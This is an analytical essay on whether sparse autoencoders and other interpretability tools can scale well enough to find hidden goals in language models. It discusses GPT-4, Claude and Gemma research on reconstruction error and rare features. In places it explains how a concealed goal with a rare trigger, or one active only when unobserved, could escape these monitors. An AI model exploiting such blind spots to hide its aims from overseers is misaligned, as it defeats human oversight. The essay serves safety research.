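# Doubts that interpretability can cover and scale enough to detect hidden goals in AI models

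## What finding a hidden goal inside a model would require

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model: which properties of its input the model represents, and what it computes from them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers that make up a large language model, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers why the model gave one answer and not another. One of the most ambitious uses researchers have in mind for better tools is exposing a hidden goal, meaning an aim that shapes a model's behaviour but that its developers did not intend and the model does not disclose. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that future systems, if developers train them like today's, could acquire goals that conflict with human interests and still appear aligned. The dispute is over whether researchers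 could detect such goals by examining the inside of a model.

### The case for looking inside

Testers normally judge a model by its outputs. This works badly for detecting deceit, because a model that is hiding something can give testers the answers they want. In a footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares this to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The answer may tell you something, but you would not rely on it. The essay is probably the best-known statement of the hopeful view of interpretability.

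Faking internal states looks harder than faking behaviour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the internal algorithms behind deception and honesty should differ even where the behaviour matches. Ordinary training rewards outputs, so it puts no direct pressure on a model's internals to look innocent. Amodei compares interpretability to an exam and training to coursework. He warns developers against training a model on what the tools show, since the model might then learn to pass the exam.

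A network can be trained to mislead an interpretability method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which adversaries trained networks to produce whatever attribution map they chose. An attribution map shows which parts of the input mattered to the output. People tampered with these networks deliberately, so the work doesn't show that a model could do the same unaided.

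Amodei would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, a "true 'MRI for AI'". He wants a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie and seek power. Anthropic's own goal, he says, is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at around 3%. He also fears that very powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan is ready. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, soon disputed the word "reliably".

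### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation can be thought of as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of the word in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not satisfied with any of them. Their working assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. If this holds, reading a model means finding those directions.

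It is hard to find a goal by examining single neurons, each one number in the list, because most neurons in large language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with *n*.

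Elhage and colleagues observed this in networks small enough to inspect. They trained a network to represent five invented features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. When features overlap, reading one direction also picks up traces of its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together, so the overlap does little harm. A hidden goal that matters only on unusual occasions would be a rare feature of this kind.

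### How a sparse autoencoder works

The tool that has drawn the most work is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each activation from a handful of them. Researchers call an entry in the dictionary a latent, and hope that each latent matches one feature. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard version. With simplified letters, for an activation x:

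- Encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + a). The matrix E scores the activation against every latent, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative scores into zero. The result z lists how active each latent is.
- Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b. Each column of D is one latent's direction. The decoder adds up the active ones in proportion to z.
- Training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term punishes a bad copy. The second, the sparsity penalty, punishes the total activity of the latents, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two.

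The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. Gao and colleagues therefore used a cruder rule called TopK, which keeps the k highest scores, sets all others to zero and drops the penalty from the loss. Under either rule, the SAE is trained without labels for the features, which are named afterwards.

The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the part of the activation x that the SAE's copy x̂ misses. To evaluate an SAE over many activations, researchers divide its average squared error by the average squared error of always predicting the mean activation. The fraction of variance explained is one minus that ratio, so 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean.

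Consider a made-up case with three dimensions, four latents and k = 2, where the offsets and the mean activation are zero. The encoder scores each latent by taking the dot product of its direction and the activation, which is (2.0, 0.9, 0.7).

| Latent (invented label) | Direction | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | yes |
| Contract law | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.1 | yes |
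| An aim the model conceals | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.3 | no |
| Cooking | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.64 | no |

The copy is 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 0.66, 0.88), and the error is (0, 0.24, −0.18). The error's squared length is 0.09, against 5.30 for the activation, so the SAE explains 98.3% of the variance in this example. The error is exactly 0.3 times the third direction, so the concealed aim is entirely in the 1.7% that the SAE left out.

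The example was constructed to make the point, but evidence from real models also suggests that components with a small share of the variance can strongly affect behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Gurnee and others that split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part, built from directions tied to the words the model is disposed to produce, held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. The experiment used a company's private models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication, so the figures deserve some caution.

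A high score can also mislead. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could copy every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry. Its dictionary would have no structure, so nobody would learn anything from it.

### From activations to a verdict

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into decomposing it, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. Finding a hidden goal requires more. An investigator has to capture what the model represents, label those representations correctly, recognise a goal among them and show that the goal drives behaviour. If the search finds nothing, the investigator has to judge what that result means. The usual doubts about interpretability apply to different steps in this process.

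Later analysis cannot recover what the tool never captured. Reconstruction error is one source of gaps, and later measurements put it well above the 1.7% of the toy case. The choice of training text is another source. Kissane and others, whom Sharkey and colleagues cite, found that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them. An SAE would presumably also lack a latent for a hidden goal if its training text never activated that goal in the model. Larger dictionaries help, but they take more compute. Each SAE covers only one layer and typically has more parameters than the model itself has at that layer. No one knows in advance how many features there are to find.

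Mixed meanings cause trouble when researchers try to name a latent. They usually collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a person or another model what the passages have in common. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well on a standard test although it was far too broad. Bolukbasi and others got very different meanings for the same directions in BERT, an early language model, depending on which collection of texts supplied the passages. Gao and colleagues found that a check for overly broad explanations was extremely expensive to run with GPT-4 as the judge.

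Even if a latent is correctly labelled "deception", it may be active because the model is lying or because it is reading a spy novel. Sharkey and colleagues expect that it will be hard to distinguish features that only recognise deceptive behaviour from the mechanisms that cause it, though they add that an alarm which flags both could still be useful. *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*, an online forum post, asks how we will know whether we have found the deception feature. Elhage and colleagues had already noted the underlying problem, which is that real models come with no ground truth, meaning no independent record of what their features are. A goal may be even harder to identify than deception, because it might not have a latent of its own and could instead be spread over many latents with labels that seem harmless.

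To show that a feature drives a model's behaviour, researchers have to intervene by deleting or amplifying it and seeing what changes. Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, for example, and Claude began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Interventions sometimes show that a feature matters less than it first appeared to. Shi and colleagues report that deleting a French-detecting neuron raised prediction error on French text by 8% in a small model, but by only 0.2% in a model about a hundred times larger. Each intervention also needs a fresh run of the model, so testing millions of candidate features would take millions of runs.

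An investigator might try to avoid relying on the dictionary by using a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations to detect one chosen property. But a probe can find only what somebody thought to look for, and a poor score does not prove that the property is absent. Shi and colleagues show why with two features that share a single number, one pushing it to +1 and the other to −1. A method that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present 1% of the time, independently, that method recovers about 99% of the variance in each, while the best linear probe recovers at most half. In another of their examples, three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When all three are equally active, they sum to zero, so the activation is identical to one with no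 features, and no method can tell the two cases apart.

How much a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden goal depends on how often the tool detects such goals when they are present. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal and the tool never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability from 10% to about 4% if the tool detects 60% of hidden goals, and to about half a percent if it detects 95%. These rates are invented. Real ones are hard to obtain because measuring them requires models that are already known to have hidden goals. Researchers can build such models by planting a goal, but the detection rate for planted goals may not apply to goals that arise on their own, which could in principle be subtler.

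### Finding one and finding every one

Most published results in the field show that researchers found a feature for X, but safety claims often require showing that they would find every X, or nearly every one. In the forum post on pessimism, the example is horses. Researchers can show that a horse feature is active on a statement about horses, but they would need a way to tell whether any given statement is about horses. The author compares this to the difference between knowing that one substance causes cancer and being able to tell whether an arbitrary substance does. However many individual features researchers find, they haven't shown that they would find every one, because nobody publishes the features that the tool failed to find.

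In 2022, Elhage and colleagues aimed to show that certain mechanisms do not exist in a model. They reasoned that listing every feature in the model would be a large step towards this, and might also reveal dangers nobody had thought to test for. Researchers call this hope enumerative safety. It depends on coverage, because a list missing a tenth of the features supports many claims about what a model contains but hardly any about what it lacks.

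Some replies to the forum post reject the standard itself. One commenter argued that medicine gets by without claims about every case. Regulators approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and no one runs a 20-year trial to rule out deaths in year 20. Another commenter, who had set out a similar position in Google DeepMind's safety approach, agreed that guarantees seem out of reach but thought this was true of every method, because neural networks are far too complex. These arguments seem right, but they support a lower standard for interpretability without showing that the tools meet it. The comparison with medicine is also limited, because drug regulators can count the patients who fell ill in trials.

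*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that developers need high confidence in an alignment test if a significant part of a safety case rests on it. But it adds that good threat modelling might identify the settings where misalignment would matter most, and techniques suited to those settings may then be enough. Amodei's 2027 goal is also weaker than a guarantee, since it covers most problems, not all. Meeting it still means reaching a certain success rate, which a list of discovered features cannot establish. Researchers would have to count both the problems they find and the ones they miss, among problems that someone already knows are there.

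## What the dictionaries built for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet left out

In mid-2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each built sparse autoencoders for a language model they were selling. Anthropic's earlier dictionary had been for a single-layer network, and its team regarded scaling as a major worry. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described the work on Claude 3 Sonnet in May. Gao and colleagues published their paper in June, and their largest dictionary was for GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old, but the papers still matter to the dispute over hidden goals because both teams tried to estimate how much they had missed.

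Anthropic trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from Sonnet's middle layer. The training text resembled part of Sonnet's own training data, and the team used a scaling law to choose how long to train the largest dictionary on a fixed compute budget. Each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. In the largest, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves about 12 million live ones. When Amodei wrote of over 30 million features in this model, he seems to have counted the dead latents too. If a model holds a billion concepts, as he guessed, the live latents amount to about 1% of them, compared with 3% if all 34 million are counted.

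OpenAI's dictionary, with 16 million latents, was half the size of Anthropic's but had more live latents, because only 7% were dead. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They ran short of compute before the dictionary's copy of those activations had stopped improving. They also cut the text into 64-token passages, which they concede may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. A goal that a model pursues over a long conversation might never become active in such a short passage.

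Neither team claimed that its dictionary was complete. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than it took to train the model. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

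### Pasting the copy back into GPT-4

Variance explained treats every part of an activation alike, whether or not the model uses it. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured how much worse GPT-4 predicted text when they replaced the activations at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the remaining layers on those. They used the loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the actual next token. They estimated that a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute would have the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstructions.

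This doesn't mean that the dictionary lacked nine-tenths of GPT-4's concepts, because a tenfold cut in compute corresponds to a much smaller change in loss. On an older measure, which gives 0% if researchers delete the activation altogether and 100% if they leave it intact, the same dictionary scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues distrust the older measure because deleting the activation does so much damage that even a poor copy scores well by comparison. Their own measure seems the better guide to how much useful information went missing overall, although some of the damage it measures may come from distortions that the copy adds.

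Neither number helps much in judging whether an SAE's reconstruction preserves a particular goal, because both are averages over ordinary text. If a hidden goal affects one token in a million and the SAE erases it, the loss on that token might rise by 10, which would be an enormous error. But the average loss would rise by only 0.00001, too little for anyone to notice.

### An error that larger dictionaries do not remove

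Gao and colleagues trained many SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their errors. Here n is the number of latents and k the number active on each token. With k set to 32, their formula reduces to roughly:

error = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The error is a share of the variance, so 0.20 means 20%. The first term shrinks by about 31% for every tenfold increase in the dictionary's latents, and the second is constant. The table shows the error the formula gives for SAEs trained until they stop improving. The last two rows are far beyond anything the team trained.

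| Latents | Part that shrinks | Constant part | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 58% |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 1 trillion | 0.02 | 0.20 | 78% |

Allowing more active latents helps a little. At k = 128 the constant is about 0.18.

The constant surprised Gao and colleagues, since an SAE with unlimited latents could in principle copy anything. They kept it because the formula fitted much better with it than without. They don't fully understand it, but suspect that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, some of them close to pure noise. To test how SAEs handle noise, they trained some on random numbers. Doubling the dictionary removed about 3% of the error there, compared with about 16% on activations of a similar dimension from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. If the constant part of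 the error is noise, it contains no hidden goal. The fit alone can't establish that it is noise, so later researchers have had to analyze the error itself.

Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. A dictionary of the size built in 2024 would presumably explain less of a larger successor.

### Which concepts get a latent

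Templeton and colleagues looked for gaps by listing concepts Sonnet had learned and checking whether the dictionary had a latent for each. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on its last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the explanations referred specifically to the concept.

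Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the test could have missed a latent that ranked below the top five or was badly explained. But for chemical elements, the misses were related to frequency in the training text. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely, if ever, did not.

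The team repeated the exercise with 100 to 200 concepts from each of four groups: elements, cities, animals and foods. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was similar in all four, and it fell as the dictionary grew. This threshold was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to be likely to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

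The training loss explains much of this. Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction p of tokens, and each time adds a component of length s to the activation, at right angles to everything the dictionary already captures. Without a latent for the concept, each occurrence adds s² to the squared error, so learning one can reduce the average error per token by at most p × s². With a sparsity penalty of λ per unit of activity, the best value for the latent is s − λ/2, and the net reduction in loss is p × (s − λ/2)². If the component is shorter than λ/2, a latent for it doesn't reduce the loss, however common the concept is.

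If a concept seen once in 100,000 tokens and one seen once in a billion have equally long components, learning the common one is worth 10,000 times as much. For the rare concept to be worth as much, its component would have to be 100 times as long. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before training, so if the common concept's component had length 0.2, the rare one's would need an unrealistic length of 20.

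A spare latent is usually more useful for dividing a common concept more finely than for representing a rare one. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two for the same area, and the largest had eleven finer ones. Even if another latent for the common concept trims only 1% from its squared component, it is still worth 100 times as much as a first latent for the rare concept.

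Training also offers few chances to learn rare concepts. In 40 billion tokens, the common concept appears 400,000 times and the rare one 40 times. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead after it had been inactive for 10 million tokens, and trained dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. A latent that perfectly matched the once-in-a-billion concept would count as dead about 99% of the time.

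### Olah's dark matter

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of this line of research, wrote about these rare features in a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The dictionary for Sonnet had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, all of them rarer. He called these the "dark matter" of interpretability. He wrote that they might be the vast majority of a model's features, and that extracting those below some frequency might be effectively impossible without far more efficient methods.

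The estimate assumes that a coffee shop has its own feature, but it might not. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model can refer to something specific by combining general features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. If Claude stores coffee shops this way, fewer features are missing than Olah's argument implies, and the SAE's copy may contain the information even though no single latent represents the shop.

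Features that are each too rare to extract could together account for much of the error. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is 1/n as common as the most common one. If features follow this law and each adds a component of the same length when active, a dictionary holding the 12 million most common of a model's 12 billion features would miss about 29% of the variance. Anthropic's dictionaries missed 35% or less. The similarity may be a coincidence, but rare features could plausibly make up a good part of what those dictionaries missed.

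### Whether a hidden goal would be rare

Claude's knowledge of coffee shops is harmless. The frequency argument counts against finding hidden goals only if those goals are also rare, and many wouldn't be. For example, if a model secretly aimed to please whoever was rating its answers, that aim would be relevant in most conversations. If the model represented it on one token in a hundred, it would be ten million times as common as the once-in-a-billion concept, and an SAE's training objective would strongly favor learning it.

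An SAE could still miss such a goal for other reasons. The component that the goal adds to the activations might be too faint. The goal might also be active only when the model is acting as an assistant, and the text Anthropic used to train its SAEs contained none of the formatted conversations that Sonnet has with users. This omission mattered less than one might fear, because the dictionary still had a latent for dialogue and assistants that was reliably active in such conversations. Finally, if a goal added exactly the same component to every activation, the SAE would need no latent for it, because the decoder's fixed offset would absorb the component without reducing sparsity.

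A goal with a rare trigger is much more worrying. A model might behave well until it sees a certain phrase, or until it has good evidence that nobody is checking its work. The SAE's training text might contain the trigger only a few times, or never. The harm from a hidden goal need not be proportional to how often it is active, because a model might need only one occasion to do something irreversible. Olah's remark that very rare features are less important because they are uncommon is fair if the aim is to explain a model's typical behaviour, but it may not hold for hidden goals.

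The best reply is that a rare goal may be made up of common concepts. In dictionaries trained on ordinary text, Templeton and colleagues found latents for secrecy, for treacherous turns, and for biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Many latents were active both on abstract discussion of a concept and on concrete examples of it, as the latent for security flaws was on discussion of vulnerabilities and on vulnerable code. Some were also active on images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. So the latents that an SAE learns from stories about betrayal might also be active when a model plans a betrayal, even if it does so extremely rarely.

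One small experiment fits this hope. The team asked Sonnet to forget a word, and Sonnet claimed it had, though its architecture makes that impossible. Just before the false answer, a latent for inner conflict was active. When the researchers set that latent to twice its usual maximum, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. They hadn't predicted that this latent would be involved, so a probe built in advance for "lying" might not have led them to it. But they already knew that the answer was false and where in the text to look. If a behavior had a rare trigger, an investigator would first need a transcript that contains the trigger. Templeton and colleagues stress that their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

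Another possible solution is to train the SAE on more text that contains the rare concepts. This would help if a concept has to be common in the SAE's training text, rather than in the model's own, for the SAE to learn it. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell which matters because they used very similar mixtures for both. The finding by Kissane and others about refusal latents suggests that the SAE's text matters. Adding examples should work for known dangers such as bioweapons, but it is hard to see what text to add for a trigger that nobody knows about.

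### Dictionaries since 2024

Anthropic still relies on SAEs, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes them as a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. Researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model has already done something concerning, then look for the latents that were active. This requires much less of the dictionary than searching for every possible goal, because a few informative latents may be enough to explain an incident. The researchers complain that they have too much to read, since even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

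The same update reports an attempt to cut this down. Three researchers averaged the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. When asked which set of features described a turn more completely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the averaged features 77% of the time. But the averaged features were less useful for identifying a turn from among ten, with 74% correct compared with 95% for an ordinary SAE.

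Anthropic calls the first of these tests "coverage", but it measures how well the features summarise a turn, not what share of the model's features the SAE has found. The update gives no dictionary size or variance explained for any Claude model, so it offers no evidence that this share has grown since 2024. The new method makes the output easier to use and might help detect a goal that is active throughout a conversation, but it would make a brief trigger harder to find, unless the trigger sets off something that lasts for the rest of the turn. In a turn of 500 tokens, averaging shrinks a component that appears on one token to 1/500 of its length, and its squared length to 1/250,000.

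## The unexplained remainder in Gemma and Llama activations

Outsiders can't check whether the constant part of the error in Gao and colleagues' scaling law is noise, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4's activations. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark instead studied open models, namely the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They analyzed 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, large collections that other researchers had already published for these models.

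They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 or so tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The main question was how much of an SAE's error a linear map could predict from the activation x. This map multiplies x by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed offset, though the formulas below omit the offset.

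- Error: e = x − x̂, where x̂ is the SAE's copy.
- Linear error: Bx, where B is the matrix whose output comes closest to e.
- Nonlinear error: e − Bx.
- Nonlinear fraction of variance unexplained: 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx). R² is the fraction of variance explained, so this is the share of the variation in x that is still missing after adding the linear error to the copy.

Suppose an SAE does not represent one direction in the activation x. Its error along that direction is x's component there, which a matrix that projects x onto the direction predicts exactly. Now suppose the SAE has a latent for the direction but sets it to zero whenever its score is below a threshold. The error is then the whole component when the component is weak, and zero when it is strong. No matrix can reproduce this threshold, so part of the error is nonlinear.

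Linear maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict. The paper reports that a linear probe explained 70 to 95% of the variance in its squared length, although the layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few and last few layers. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so the team also tested whether the linear map was only restoring the missing length. If it were, its predictions would have pointed in almost the same direction as the activations (a cosine similarity near 1), but the similarity was around 0.5.

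These results don't show that the errors are meaningful. The linear map predicts the error from the activation, so if the activation contains noise that the SAE ignores, the map can predict that noise well.

### Why larger dictionaries leave a remainder

Larger SAEs mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant gave a good prediction of a large SAE's error on the same token. The prediction got worse as the difference in size grew, but remained fairly accurate.

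In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear fraction also stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents per token didn't change. This can happen even as the total error falls. For example, if a small dictionary leaves 25% of the variance unexplained and the map predicts 60% of that, the nonlinear part is 10% of the variance. If a larger dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and the map predicts half of that, the nonlinear part is still 10%. Allowing more active latents did reduce the nonlinear fraction. In other layers, it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, but the evidence is limited because Gemma Scope has few SAEs there.

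Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources: features the SAE hasn't learned, dense material that no small set of latents can represent, and mistakes the SAE makes about features it has learned, which they call introduced error. They suspect that introduced error makes up most of the nonlinear part. To test their method, they used an SAE's copies as artificial activations with known features and added random noise at different points. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with noise added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with noise added to the SAE's output. But the method failed on activations built from random directions, so its success may depend on how closely the artificial data resemble real features.

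If this explanation is right, the part of the error that doesn't shrink is less worrying than the name "dark matter" suggests. Introduced error distorts concepts the dictionary already has, which could still mislead an investigator. A goal with no latent would mostly be in the linear error, which larger dictionaries reduce. They may not eliminate it, because the team's fitted curve for total error levels off above the nonlinear part.

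Three experiments compared linear and nonlinear error. The first tested how well a linear probe could predict the squared length of each. If an activation is a sum of features at right angles, each either off or on at a fixed strength, a linear probe can compute its squared length exactly. For example, with two features of strengths 2 and 3, the probe (2, 3) correctly gives 4 when only the first is on and 13 when both are. Linear probes predicted the squared length of real activations almost perfectly. They did notably worse on nonlinear error than on linear error, which suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

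The team next took an SAE whose error was about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each kind. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. The nonlinear-error SAE's latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, measured by whether a language model could use a written explanation of a latent to predict when it would be active.

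Finally, they added each kind of error back to the SAE's copy and ran the rest of Gemma 2 9B on the result. Both kinds improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, and they differed only modestly in the other tests. An SAE could still explain 41% of the variance in nonlinear error, so that error has plenty of structure. The improvement also doesn't show that nonlinear error carries information of its own, because adding it back cancels any mistakes the SAE introduced.

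Engels and colleagues tried to reduce nonlinear error by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best combination of latents for each activation. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. If the SAE does introduce this error, it seems to come more from the dictionary than from the encoder. They had more success predicting the error from SAE copies taken at earlier points in the network, which accounted for 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total. The SAE's own copy predicted 50% of its nonlinear error, but this is partly true by definition, since that error is calculated using the copy.

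Training SAEs on a narrower range of text also reduces their error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same analysis to SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations on clinical text. Their error was smaller than that of Gemma Scope's general SAEs, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. This fits the idea that much linear error consists of features a dictionary could learn with enough capacity.

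Another possible reason for the remainder is that some features aren't single directions. A feature might form a circle, with different values at different points. To study how an SAE would handle such features, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to assign to each feature i to minimise Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ). Here pᵢ is how often the feature occurs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains with nᵢ latents. An on/off feature needs only one latent, so any extra latents can go to rarer features. With a circle, the SAE can keep reducing its loss by adding latents that each cover a shorter arc. Their toy SAEs could use dozens of latents on one circle before the benefit levelled off.

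Suppose the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and each feature's loss falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents assigned to it. When β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of N latents finds grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary a hundred times larger would find only about 29 times as many features. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind absorbed most of the latents, and a dictionary of 100 million found just 3 million features. That would make a rarely active goal even less likely to get a latent. But in Michaud and colleagues' toy data, the SAEs stopped adding latents early when the points also varied in distance from the centre. They leave open which case real models resemble, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of those models' features.

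### Whether the errors do unusual damage

Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. If SAE errors were harmless noise, the two changes should have had about the same effect. Gurnee called the errors pathological, and his finding suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something the model relied on.

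Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment on about 2 million tokens and got the same result, but they thought the comparison was unfair. Gurnee's random moves were equally likely to go in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. So they moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two artificial activations that varied in the same way as real ones, and made the move as long as the SAE's error. They also tried the difference between two real activations. The damage from both kinds of move was much closer to the damage from the SAE's error. At layer 6 the amounts were nearly equal for most of the SAEs tested, but results at other layers varied considerably, and the paper doesn't explain why.

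Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Pushing one activation towards the SAE's reconstruction of a second had almost the same effect on the model's output as pushing it towards the second activation itself. The output changed slightly later when the activation was pushed towards the reconstruction, which they took as a sign of some information loss.

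Lee and Heimersheim's reply removes a good reason to think that SAE errors are unusually harmful. The errors are still harmful, because the changes used in the fairer comparison also do real damage. Per unit of length, the errors in GPT-2 small seem to matter about as much as ordinary differences between activations. The Gemma 2 9B result is consistent with that, since each kind of error mattered in proportion to its size.

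### Room for a small signal

An SAE that explains 80% of the variance in a model's activations leaves 20% unexplained. If a hidden goal had its own direction carrying 0.5% of the variance, the unexplained share would be 40 times as large as the goal's. Even if the SAE explained 99%, the unexplained share would be twice as large. A rarely active goal could carry far less variance. If it made up 2% of an activation's squared length when active, and was active on one token in a thousand, it would carry about 0.002% of the variance, which is one ten-thousandth of the 20% left unexplained by the first SAE.

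A high score for variance explained can't rule out a hidden goal, because later layers can amplify a small unexplained component enough to decide the model's output. In an activation of length 1, a component with 0.5% of the squared length is about 0.07 long. If later layers multiplied it by 100 when scoring a possible next token, that token's score would rise by about 7 and its odds would grow about 1,100-fold.

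The unexplained remainder shows only that there is room for a hidden goal, and it may consist largely of material unrelated to goals. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. When they removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no such latents appeared, so the dense structure came from the model, not from training the SAE. Some of the latents tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others promoted words beginning with a particular letter. A few matched directions that contribute a lot to an activation's length but have little direct effect on the next token.

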